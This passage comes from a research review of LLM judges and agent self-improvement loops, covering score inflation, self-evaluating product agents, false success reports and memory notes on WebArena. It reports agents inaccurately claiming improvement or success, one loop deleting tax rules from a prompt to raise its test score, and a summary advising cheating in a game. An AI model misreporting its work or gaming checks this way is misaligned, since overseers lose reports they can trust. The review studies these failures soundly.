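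Shared blind spots can't be the whole explanation, because the offline judge had them too and its scores stayed near the human ones. The same result is evidence against the simplest alternative, that a model prefers its own style, because a preference for GPT-3.5's prose should have raised the offline scores as well. Models do show this preference in other settings. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found it across six model families, whose revisions became more fluent without necessarily becoming better translations. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a panel of eight models ranked its own medical conversations higher than outside judges did, although Claude Opus scored its own work more harshly than the outside judges did.

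The evidence better supports the explanation that the judge rewards visible change. A judge given its old comments along with the revised essay may raise the score because the author followed them. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) gives an example in which a refined answer scores 7 alone and 8 when shown with the original. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed answers only by adding a sentence that said the answer had been carefully revised. Scores from Llama-3.1-8B rose by 0.41 to 1.15 points out of 10, depending on the benchmark. Favorable cues as a group had almost no effect on GPT-4.1's scores, so this bias varies greatly between models.

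However, visible change doesn't explain why it should matter how much of the history the author saw. A judge that saw one earlier round had the same kind of evidence of change whether the author saw one round or three, yet the gap was significant only when the author saw one. That favors the shared-history account, but only weakly. Each setting had only 23 essays, and one gap can be statistically significant while another of nearly the same size is not, so the claim needs a direct test of whether the two gaps differ.

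Earlier scores may also influence later ones. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave eight judges the same 20 texts with and without a note containing a low score from a supposed earlier attempt. Seven judges gave lower ratings with the note, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell by 0.71 points out of 5. In *AMEL* (2026), a judge's own earlier verdicts in a conversation shifted its later ones, and negative verdicts had more influence than positive ones. Such anchoring should have held the essay scores down at first, since the original drafts scored lowest. It might help explain why the scores stayed high once they had risen, but neither study tested that.

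The history therefore seems necessary for the inflation in GPT-3.5, but it is unclear which part of the history causes it. One way to find out would be to resubmit an old draft as a new revision. This happened by accident in the sample GPT-3.5 run, when the author returned an essay unchanged. The judge lowered its score for details from 9 to 7 and for depth from 9 to 8. The drop could be a penalty for making no visible change, or random variation in the judge's output.

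### Revision with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full essay experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know how large the gap is in current models. Tan and colleagues used human graders but had no in-loop score to compare with the human grades.

The closest newer experiment is in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers for ten rounds without a judge. With output randomness set to zero, the first round changed about 6% of the text and the last about 0.03%. On average, the model started returning an abstract unchanged after fewer than three rounds. For ten of the abstracts, Gemini 3.5 Flash, as an outside judge, compared the original, the first revision and the tenth, and chose the tenth every time. Because the judge was shown the versions together and no person graded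 them, the result can't rule out that models favor the same kind of writing.

Compulsory editing may also explain some of the decline that human graders saw in the last rounds of GPT-3.5's essays, regardless of how the scores changed. Pan and colleagues instructed the judge to suggest improvements even to a good essay, and the author to make real edits instead of copying the text. GPT-5.5, by contrast, was free to leave a finished abstract alone.

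### Improvements that a judge fails to credit

A model judge can also miss a real gain. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. They used four kinds of error, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, to produce 2,000 flawed answers. A model then revised each answer twice, once with a short simulated user comment on how to fix the error and once without it. The researchers knew what was wrong with every answer, so they could check whether each revision had repaired it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this check with the correct fix in its prompt, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators.

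The same model, without the fix in its prompt, then compared the two revisions and chose the better one or declared a tie.

| | Gemini 3 Flash revises | Qwen3-8B revises |
|---|---|---|
| Errors repaired without feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Errors repaired with feedback | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| Judge preferred the version without feedback | 37.8% | 34.3% |
| Judge preferred the version with feedback | 27.2% | 51.2% |
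| Judge chose correctly when only the version with feedback repaired the error | 54.6% | 80.8% |

Feedback raised the repair rate by 9 to 32 percentage points. Even a comment saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 3 to 10 points. Yet for Gemini 3 Flash, the judge preferred the revision made without feedback more often than the one made with it. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, because often both revisions had repaired the error and the one made without feedback could be better in other ways. The last row excludes pairs in which both revisions repaired the error, and the judge still chose correctly only a little more than half the time for Gemini 3 Flash.

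The judge could notice the errors, preferring the original answer to a flawed version at least 96.6% of the time. It was less reliable when the two versions also differed in other ways. Revisions made with feedback contained more substantive corrections, while those made without it contained more changes to tone, length and formatting, which the judge tended to reward. After two rounds of revision, when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred it in just 34.2% of cases.

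The study also offers some support for the idea of shared blind spots. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could repair the error itself without help, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback to do so. A model that can't find an error may also fail to give credit for fixing it, although some errors could be harder for any model to see.

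Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same preference in 1,000 examples from real conversations, where the judge favored the versions that each model wrote without feedback. This evidence is weaker. A revision counted as successful if it did what the user had asked, which gives an advantage to the version written with access to the request, and human annotators often disagreed with the automatic verdicts. People also did not compare the pairs of revisions, because the answers were too long and technical for the annotators to compare reliably.

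Whether a planted error was repaired doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Feedback to Gemini 3 Flash cut the share of unrepaired errors from 13.7% to 4.4%, but a developer who relied on this judge would have discarded that feedback.

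## A product agent that called every change an improvement

Unlike essays that a model grades itself, a sign-up page has a measurable outcome, because each visitor either signs up or leaves. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly revise such a page for simulated visitors, and varied only the evaluator that decided which revisions to keep. The agent predicted that each of its 54 changes would increase signups, but signups stayed level or fell after 30 of them (56%).

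### The page, the visitors and the three evaluators

The agent could edit the landing page, the sequence of sign-up steps and the marketing text of a small web app. After each edit, a program calculated how likely visitors were to sign up, using four properties: whether the page had a clear sign-up button, how large the page was, how many steps sign-up took and how long the text was. It then counted how many of a fixed group of simulated visitors signed up. The program used the same random numbers throughout a run, so the count could change only if one of those properties did.

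Park and Choi ran the simulator on a separate network that the agent could not reach. They placed a secret string there, confirmed at the start of every run that the agent could not fetch it, and searched the agent's output for it after every change. The string never appeared. The agent could therefore raise the count only by changing the page.

One of three evaluators decided whether to keep each change:

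- The self-report evaluator accepted any change that the agent had actually made and described as an improvement.
- The judge was a stronger model than the agent. It read the complete files, the differences from the current version and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions can cost signups.
- The outcome evaluator accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

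The harness kept accepted changes on the live page and undid rejected ones. Each evaluator controlled three runs of six changes, 18 in all. The runs started from an average of 33.3 signups.

| Evaluator | Accepted changes with no gain or a loss | Accepted improvements | Mean peak signups | Mean final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
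| Measured outcome | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

### What each evaluator kept

The self-report evaluator accepted every proposal, so its 56% error rate is the share of proposals that were bad. The agent called every change an improvement, so its reports can't help anyone choose between changes. Its claims aren't strange, because its task was to raise signups and it had no reason to make a change it expected to fail.

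In the first of these runs, the agent removed two sign-up steps, and signups rose from 33 to 47. A new headline and a clear button raised them to 95, and removing a verification step raised them to 104. The agent then added customer endorsements, an email box and a testimonial, which lowered signups by 6, 1 and 6, so the run ended at 91. All three additions are standard marketing advice, and the agent called each one an improvement. Across the three runs, signups fell from an average peak of 95.0 to an average of 76.7, or 19%.

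The judge was more selective, but not clearly better at telling good changes from bad. Four of the nine changes it accepted reduced signups, and it rejected three of the eight real improvements. Picking nine of the 18 changes at random would have done at least this well about one time in three.

The judge gave sensible reasons for its decisions. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits as a cleaner design, but the page became larger and signups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites that raised signups by 15 and 16 because it suspected broken links. It also rejected the removal of a verification step, which raised signups by 7, because the extra accounts would be unverified. The simulator counts every signup equally, but a real company might agree with the judge about that change.

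The outcome evaluator's rule guarantees that it makes no errors and that its page never gets worse, so the informative result is the other two evaluators' errors. Under each of the three evaluators, 56% of the agent's proposals were bad, which gives no sign that feedback about outcomes taught the agent to propose better changes. The outcome evaluator produced a better final page by keeping the right changes.

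### A task whose success is visible in the files

Park and Choi then gave the agent a task with five requirements that anyone could check in the files: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three sign-up steps and 40 to 80 words of text. Every evaluator had the list. The same judge now made no errors, accepting each change that met more of the requirements and rejecting the rest. Half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report still achieved nothing, because the agent kept polishing the page and reporting progress after it had met all five requirements.

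In an earlier version of this task, 17% of the changes the judge accepted were useless. The harness cut off part of the judge's input and did not show the judge what each change altered. The errors disappeared once Park and Choi fixed the harness.

They conclude that the judge failed on the sign-up task because it lacked access to the outcome rather than skill. The control supports this, but the two tasks also differ in difficulty, since checking five requirements is easier than predicting how visitors will respond to a design. A closer control would keep the sign-up task and give the judge the simulator's formula. The judge could already work out the page size and text length from the files, but it was not given how much each affected signups and could not infer this from its record of past verdicts, which did not include the results.

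### Accept or reject, without the numbers

The outcome evaluator normally told the agent how many signups each change had gained or lost. That information, rather than the evaluator's selection of changes, might have produced the better page. To test this, Park and Choi did three more runs in which the agent learned only whether the evaluator had accepted its change. These runs ended at an average of 110.0 signups, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers. Individual runs ended at 104, 104 and 122 without the numbers and at 92, 117 and 130 with them, so the difference of three signups is little evidence that the numbers helped.

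The agent evidently didn't need the numbers to reach a similar result. But the verdict was based on the outcome, so the agent could still tell from it whether signups had risen. To separate selection from feedback completely, the experiment would need another condition, in which the evaluator uses the outcome but the agent receives an uninformative message.

### Simulated visitors and real ones

The experiment is a pilot with one agent model, one judge model and three runs per condition. Park and Choi also chose the simulator's weights, and different weights would change every number in the table. For example, the agent's own reports would have looked more accurate if endorsements had attracted simulated visitors. Park and Choi claim only that the direction of the gap should carry over. To support this, they cite research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two-thirds of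 the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help or did harm.

Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error. Their draft plan counted an accepted change as an error only if its effect was exactly zero. By that definition, no evaluator made any errors on the sign-up task, because every bad change that the judge or the self-report evaluator accepted was a loss. They disclose the revision and report both versions. The new definition is more sensible, since a loss is worse than no effect.

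The outcome evaluator would be less reliable with real visitors. If about 100 independent visitors signed up per round, chance alone would give the count a standard deviation of up to 10, enough to hide losses of 6, 1 and 6. An evaluator that accepted every increase would then keep some harmful changes by luck, much as the loops studied by Hu and Tang kept versions that had merely scored well.

The idea for the experiment came from a real web service, which Park and Choi do not name. An agent loop there ran for 61 cycles over six weeks and judged its own work. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. This doesn't show that self-evaluation caused the poor results, because the product might have failed to attract users under any evaluator, but it is a reason to run an experiment. When the operators brought in an outside evaluator, they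 also began rewarding real results instead of new analysis, so either change could explain why the agent then started releasing features.

### Would a better judge be enough?

A more capable judge can make better use of its evidence, but it can't use evidence it never receives. Two other studies help separate the effects of a weak judge from those of missing evidence.

The first concerns A/B tests, in which a website randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and compares the results. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, gave Gemini 3 Flash screenshots of both versions from 330 past tests and asked which had won. Its answers agreed with the recorded winners at a Cohen's kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a set of 159 tests, Flash scored 0.21 and the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.18.

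Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B tests did no better. They were right 48.5% of the time on 50 tests, although they often agreed with one another. The two Gemini models also agreed with each other (0.74) far more than with the results. Adding more judges would therefore mostly repeat the same mistaken beliefs about design. Since a stronger model and human experts both failed, the screenshots probably don't contain enough information.

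Some tests may still be predictable. The judge's repeated votes clearly favored one version in about half of the tests, and among those with statistically significant results, kappa rose to 0.31. A follow-up with a stricter threshold gave a kappa of −0.10, but on only 33 predictions. Dooskin's company sells a product based on such judgments, which makes the negative findings more credible and the 0.31 result less so.

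The other study shows judges failing even though the evidence was available. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analyzed customer-service agents whose work changes a database, for example by issuing a refund. These agents report on what they have already done, whereas the sign-up agent predicted what visitors would do. In just under half of the failed airline and retail tasks, the agent wrongly reported success. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, although those tasks may differ in other ways.

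Advani had five judge models assess records of the conversations under several prompts. The best combination of judge and prompt had a 64% chance of rating a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where guessing gives 50%. Adding the full task specification did not raise that figure. But simple classifiers based on word frequencies reached 83% to 85% on tasks they had not seen, so the records contained useful evidence. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as a sign of success.

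These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The classifiers also had an advantage unrelated to model size, because Advani trained them on conversations with known outcomes. Checking a judge against real results can show which signs of success are misleading.

A better judge may therefore be enough when the record contains the answer, as it did in the five-requirement task, but it will probably also need measured results when success depends on how visitors behave.

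### Agents that score their own moves

An accurate judgment helps an agent only if the agent can use it to improve its next attempt. *S3Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in seven text-based games. With each move, the agent predicted the reward it would earn, but it never saw the true rewards. It carried either the record of earlier games or its own summary of them into the next game. After every three practice games, it played three evaluation games, usually under stricter rules. The evaluation games were not added to its memory.

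Across 116,117 moves, the agents judged whether each move had earned a reward. Their accuracy was lowest in a game based on chess, at 50%, and highest in Plants vs. Zombies and Snake, at 88%. The higher figures are partly due to the number of moves that earned nothing. In the chess-based game, the agents expected a reward but received none on 37% of moves.

More accurate judging during practice did not predict a larger improvement in the next evaluation score (correlation −0.01). This is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter, because each evaluation score came from only three games, and that much noise could hide a modest relationship.

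The agents' summaries suggest another reason why the link is missing. In a game about trust, the advice in GPT-5.5's summary was to cheat whenever the payoffs favored cheating, and the agent improved much more with this summary than with the full record. In Snake, the advice in GPT-4o's summary was to move toward food while avoiding walls and the snake's own body. This advice is correct but too general to determine which way to turn on a particular board, and the score fell from 1 to 0.

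One improvement measure in *S3Gym* adds up the amounts by which later scores exceed the first score and ignores scores that fall below it. An agent that never changed would therefore appear to improve whenever one of its later scores exceeded the first by chance.

### A judge that advises but does not decide

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) proposes limiting the judge's authority instead of trying to perfect its judgment. Wahi's system improves prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts and other legal documents. The judge can reject an edit to a prompt but can't overrule the other checks. One model proposes an edit, and fixed rules reject it if, for example, it changes too much at once or breaks the output format. The judge then looks for problems the rules can't catch, such as advice that fits only one training example. If the edit passes both checks, the system applies it,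 reruns the tests and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

Over about 50 rounds, the system automatically rejected or reversed edits 13 times. In six of those cases, the judge had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. A system that left the decision to the judge would have kept all six edits. Wahi does not report how many good edits the judge blocked, which matters because Park and Choi's judge rejected more than a third of the real improvements.

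Wahi also tried to make a judge of code quality more accurate. The judge initially agreed with the reference ratings on 25 of 54 code directories (46%), and four rewrites of its instructions failed to raise that. Requiring it to give its reasons before its score raised agreement to 28 directories (52%). These figures come from single runs, and a model had supplied 39 of the reference ratings, so the results are too weak to show that better instructions can't help or that asking for reasons first does.

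When the judge has less authority, the tests matter more, and they can be wrong too. In some of Wahi's test sets, a language model decides whether each answer passes, so a judge still influences the final decision. In another case, a data error labeled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the evaluation counted this as a mistake, so the loop deleted the tax rules from the prompt to raise its score.

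## Web agents with written memory: repeated runs and shuffled tasks

Reflexion uses a note only to retry the task that produced it. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) and ReasoningBank also use notes on different tasks, so their scores can be evidence of learning across tasks. Researchers have tested both mainly on web agents, which read pages, click and type in a browser. The usual benchmark is WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working test websites, including a shop, a discussion forum, a map and the code-hosting service GitLab.

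### From finished tasks to notes

In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), an agent worked through a list of tasks in sequence. After each task, a language model read the record and judged whether the agent had succeeded. If it judged the task a success, the model extracted a workflow, a short description of a routine and the steps that carry it out. It replaced specific details with placeholders, so "dry cat food" became a slot for any product name. The harness added the workflow to the agent's prompt for later tasks. Workflows could build on one another. On the map site, for example, the agent first recorded how to find a place by name, and later extended that routine to look up the place's zip code.

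*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores more general advice and also takes lessons from failures. A model labels each attempt a success or a failure and writes a few memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. For a new task, the harness retrieves the items from the most similar earlier tasks. The model's labels were right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. This seems to have done little harm, since success rates were similar with simulated judges whose accuracies ranged from 70% to 90%.

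Both papers reported clear gains on WebArena. The ReasoningBank figures cover 684 of the tasks.

| Memory system | Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | GPT-4 | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| ReasoningBank | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |

The 23.5% in the first row is a published score for an agent that also saw each page's HTML code. A run without the HTML, which is closer to the AWM agent, scored 15.0%.

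Many WebArena tasks share a template, such as the same question about different brands, so a workflow might help only because it nearly solves the next task. Wang and colleagues checked this by keeping one task per template. AWM still scored 33.2%, compared with 20.5% for the agent without memory, which is good evidence that its workflows helped GPT-4 with more than near-copies of earlier tasks. But the benefit shrank with newer models. When Ouyang and colleagues ran AWM as a comparison, it raised the score by 3.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lowered it by 0.9 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

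### Three runs and three task orders

Studies of web agents usually report a single run through the tasks in one fixed order. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research (2026) repeated the runs and shuffled the tasks. They tested the memory methods AWM and ReasoningBank on three benchmarks: WebArena; VisualWebArena, whose 910 tasks also require the agent to understand images; and SCUBA, with 267 usable tasks in customer-management software. GPT-5-mini acted as the agent and wrote the memory notes.

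The researchers ran each setting three times in full. On the first two benchmarks, they used the default task order and two random ones. They also gave the note-writing model the true result of each task instead of a judge's guess. This should favor the memory systems, and it rules out a judge's mistakes as an explanation for poor results.

The runs varied even without memory. On the 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of the three no-memory runs were 4.4 points apart. The gap was 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. The researchers compared the standard deviation with and without memory for two systems on 12 groups of tasks. It was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 cases, lower in five and the same in two.

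A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, so any single case is weak evidence. If memory had no effect on variation, the chance of at least 17 increases among the 22 changes would be below 1%. But that calculation assumes the cases are independent, and they are not fully independent because the two systems share no-memory runs. The pattern was weaker with other models in further WebArena tests, where ReasoningBank increased the variation in seven of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and five of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

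The extra variation plausibly arises because a lucky or unlucky attempt can affect every later task when the agent has memory, rather than only one result. On the map site, the route planner sometimes failed to load, and the agent estimated the driving distance from the straight-line distance between two coordinates. Some of these estimates passed, so the model stored the method as a useful strategy. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the method afterward.

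The average success rates were as follows:

| Benchmark and system | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, AWM | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, AWM | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

Without memory, the agent scored 54.8% on WebArena and 54.9% on VisualWebArena. With tasks in the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points over this baseline on WebArena, with a p-value of 0.23. If memory made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. With three more runs per condition, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07, still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

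The average change was small, but the changes on individual sites were larger. In the first three runs, ReasoningBank gained 7.0 points on shopping and 5.4 on GitLab, but lost 4.6 on the map site and 6.2 on tasks that span several sites. With six runs, some sites showed statistically significant gains and others significant losses. So the notes may have had real effects that partly canceled out in the average.

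Under the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank's gain on WebArena became an average loss of 4.5 points, and AWM lost slightly more. Two other models also showed losses in one shuffled order, 3.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better with shuffled tasks. A gain in the default order is therefore not enough to predict a gain in another.

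### Difficulty and the shape of the curve

By default, WebArena presents tasks in numerical order, and the low-numbered tasks tend to be easier. Ye and colleagues plotted a 30-task moving average of the no-memory agent's success rate. In two of the three sequences they show, the average started at around 75% and fell below 40% after about 150 tasks. They suggest that the benchmark's creators began with simple tasks and added harder ones later.

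Task order affects how to read any plot of success over a stream of tasks. Suppose an agent without memory solves 80% of easy tasks, 60% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones. If it attempts them in that order, its curve falls from 80% to 40%. In the reverse order, the curve rises from 40% to 80%, which looks like rapid learning even though the agent has not changed.

Now suppose a second agent takes useful notes and meets the same tasks, from easy to hard:

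| Tasks | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 (easy) | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 21–40 (medium) | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| 41–60 (hard) | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The second agent's score falls by 30 points even though its notes are becoming more useful. The last column shows the improvement because both agents face the same tasks at the same positions, so the effect of difficulty cancels out. Chance can still affect the difference, since one task in a block of 20 changes a score by 5 points. A real comparison therefore needs several runs.

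Both original papers included a no-memory agent in their plots. For AWM, Wang and colleagues describe a fast learning curve over the first 40 map tasks, but the slope is weak evidence because a running average of a few tasks can vary widely. The gap between the agents with and without memory is more informative. It reached 22.5 points after a few dozen tasks, and the final map scores were 43.3% with memory and 25.5% without.

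Ye and colleagues compared average scores over the same complete set of tasks, so difficulty alone can't explain the loss they found. The order must have affected the notes or how useful they were. If easy tasks come first, the agent has many successes to learn from and can apply those lessons to harder tasks. If hard tasks come first, more of the early notes describe failures, and they may give the wrong cause.

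Shuffling also separates similar tasks. WebArena tasks from the same template often have neighboring numbers, so in the default order an agent can apply a note to a near-copy of the task before its memory fills with other advice. Running the tasks from hard to easy while keeping similar ones together would help separate the two explanations. Some tasks also alter the websites, for example by creating a project. Ye and colleagues compare all three orders with one set of scores from an agent without memory, reasoning that it treats each task independently. Running that agent in the shuffled orders as well would show whether changes left on the websites contributed to the loss.

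### A newer model without memory

On the 684 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini scored 55.3% without memory. The best ReasoningBank score in the original comparison, before adding extra attempts, was 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing these two scores doesn't show whether memory helps, because the studies used different models and harnesses. The Gemini agent scored 46.7% without memory, so its 53.9% could include a real gain from memory.

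If a new memory system beats an older one but also uses a better model, the higher score doesn't show that its memory is better. When Ye and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in their harness, ReasoningBank raised the model's score by 2.0 points in the default order, from 49.0% to 51.0%. The original gain was 7.2 points, but with a different harness and set of tasks.

Newer models probably need fewer notes because they already know more about using websites. A workflow for searching an online shop helps an agent that would otherwise struggle, but adds little for one that already searches well. The notes then take up space in the prompt and may distract the agent. GPT-5-mini still had room to improve, since people solve about 78% of WebArena tasks.

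Notes also use part of the agent's budget. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, compared memory with simply allowing the agent more steps. They counted tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, for both the agent and the memory system. The agents with memory had up to 10 steps per task. The agent without memory had up to 15, and the harness removed duplicate text from its pages. These are the averages over three runs on four WebArena sites with Gemini 3 Flash:

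| Agent | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, up to 15 steps | 44.8% | 73,600 |
| AWM, up to 10 steps | 39.3% | 99,300 |
| ReasoningBank, up to 10 steps | 39.3% | 82,600 |

The agent without memory also had the highest average with the two other models, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen 3.6-27B, but with GPT-5.4-mini it used slightly more tokens than the two memory systems in the table.

The extra steps account for only part of the gap. With Gemini 3 Flash and the same 10-step limit, an agent with neither memory nor shortened pages scored about 41.4% when sites are weighted by number of tasks, slightly better than both memory systems. Hajimiri and colleagues caution that the tasks are largely self-contained. Memory could help more where a later task depends on information from an earlier one.

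### Notes about actions the agent cannot take

To find out why memory hurt, Ye and colleagues read some of the notes that ReasoningBank had produced. The advice in many of them was to use an API, an interface through which programs exchange data directly. This is often good advice, but the agent could use only a browser, and nobody had told the model that wrote the notes. In other notes, the advice was to ask the user for confirmation, but no user was there to reply, so an agent that followed it could wait until its time ran out.

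The agent drew irrelevant lessons from ambiguous tasks. In one task, the user ground their teeth and wanted to see something that could help. The benchmark's creators wanted the agent to find a mouth guard in the shop, but it gave general medical advice instead. After failing, it wrote a note about gathering a patient's details before offering medical guidance.

Even the true results could mislead. In another task, the agent correctly answered that the user had spent $0.00 on a given date, but the automatic check accepted only "0" and marked the answer wrong. The model then drew a lesson from an error the agent hadn't made, noting that missing orders might belong to another account.

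The researchers tried to improve the notes by giving the writer more information: the scoring criteria for the finished task, messages about failed clicks and other actions, and instructions not to recommend APIs or user confirmation. With all three, ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. Ye and colleagues calculate that this recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. Compared with the no-memory agent, ReasoningBank had lost a total of 9.1 points across the two orders. The changes recovered 4.0 of those points, or about 44%, so the agent still did worse with memory than without it.

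This supports the diagnosis, but the repair would probably help less in practice. The researchers wrote the new instructions after reading notes from the same benchmarks, and a company rarely has exact scoring criteria for its customers' requests. The cause of the rest of the loss is also unclear.

### When updating makes memory worse

Repeatedly rewriting notes may be part of the problem. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with expert demonstrations of ALFWorld's household chores. In one condition, the model read all the demonstrations and wrote its memory in one pass. In the other, it received the same demonstrations in small batches and updated its memory after each batch. The agent scored 17 to 38 points lower with the continually updated memory. Bad experience can't explain this gap, because both memories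 came from the same correct demonstrations.

A memory can also help at first and then lose its benefit as more examples are added. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, an agent with AWM solved 64% of the test tasks when its workflows came from eight examples, but only 20% when they came from 128, the same as without memory.

One experiment used ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of colored grids. The researchers picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, then had the model write and update notes from the correct solutions. By the tenth round of updates, its accuracy on those puzzles had fallen to 52.6%. Some of this drop may be due to chance, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail on the next try even without notes.

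A larger test, with ten runs per condition, gives a fairer estimate of the loss. On 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least some of the time, its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of notes and 38.5% after ten rounds. The loss was about 20 points, which is still large but well below the 47 points estimated from the smaller test.

The researchers then restricted how the model could change its memory. Accuracy was 43.2% when it could rewrite existing notes and 64.0% when it could only add and delete them. When it had only the original records of solved puzzles and no notes, accuracy was 76.6%. Each rewrite can drop a detail or a condition, and the next rewrite starts from the damaged version. A note to check for a total row "in the March file" might become advice to check every file, and later a rule to delete the last row of every file.

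Stronger models did not entirely avoid the problem. Four agents with full control over their own memory each scored above their no-memory level at some point and then declined. Peak scores are partly luck, so the final scores are a better guide. At the end, after 400 steps, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 10 points below their no-memory scores, GLM 5.2 was level, and Claude Sonnet 5 was 8 points ahead.

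### Tasks met only once

*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, studies agents that attempt each task only once, so they can apply what they learn only to different tasks. Hu started from Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a method in which a model maintains a growing playbook of advice for an agent. Hu added a second memory for the model that edits the playbook, so that model could also learn to write better advice.

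Neither of two versions of ACE reliably beat ordinary ACE on AppWorld, a benchmark of related tasks in everyday apps. With a smaller model, the second memory made the playbook much longer and the results worse. On Toolathlon, where the tasks are harder and more varied, ACE itself did not consistently beat agents without a playbook. This fits the idea that notes help most when later tasks resemble earlier ones, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

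Hu also audited 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had a problem with the benchmark, and in 35 the agent also made a clear error. The audit covered only frequently failed tasks, so it doesn't show how common such problems are overall. But they make learning from failures risky because, as with the rejected answer of $0.00, an agent that looks for its own mistake after every failed task will sometimes write a lesson about a mistake it never made.

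### Memory with more careful upkeep

The best evidence for written memory comes from *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system designed to avoid several of these problems. The agent attempts each task eight times with the same memory. A judge checks the attempts for failures and for successes that happened for the wrong reasons. If at least one attempt falls short, a model compares all eight and writes a lesson that includes when it applies. The model then checks the lesson against related notes, and can add or delete notes but not rewrite them.

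On 764 WebArena tasks, Hippo raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 64.2% to 72.9%, while AWM (64.0%) and ReasoningBank (64.4%) made almost no difference. With three other models, Hippo raised the rate by 7.4 to 8.7 points. These scores are averages over eight attempts per task and three complete runs, so the rise doesn't come from counting only the best attempt. However, the agent has to make all eight attempts to write the lessons, which would be a lot of computation for a user who needs only one answer.

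The update method made a large difference here too. Hippo scored 70.1% when it only added notes, but 54.6%, well below the agent without memory, when it could rewrite them. In a longer test on coding tasks, AWM and ReasoningBank helped at first but eventually fell below the no-memory agent. After 400 tasks, Hippo solved 82% of 50 unseen tasks, compared with 66% for the version that only added notes. Hippo had kept 83 notes, compared with 665 for ReasoningBank.

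The WebArena gain depends partly on Hippo's judge having seen the correct answers. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a customer had spent on food. All eight attempts failed, and the judge explained that the total should include a share of the shipping cost. On a later question about home decorations, all eight attempts without memory gave $260.69, while all eight with the resulting note gave the expected $265.69. The note transferred to a new question, but it mainly taught the agent how this benchmark counts spending. AWM and ReasoningBank also had access to the correct answers in this study, so that access doesn't explain Hippo's advantage over them.

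This objection doesn't apply to the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, because the judge saw neither the correct solution nor the test results. Hippo raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 81.5% to 88.5%, while ReasoningBank reached 82.5%.

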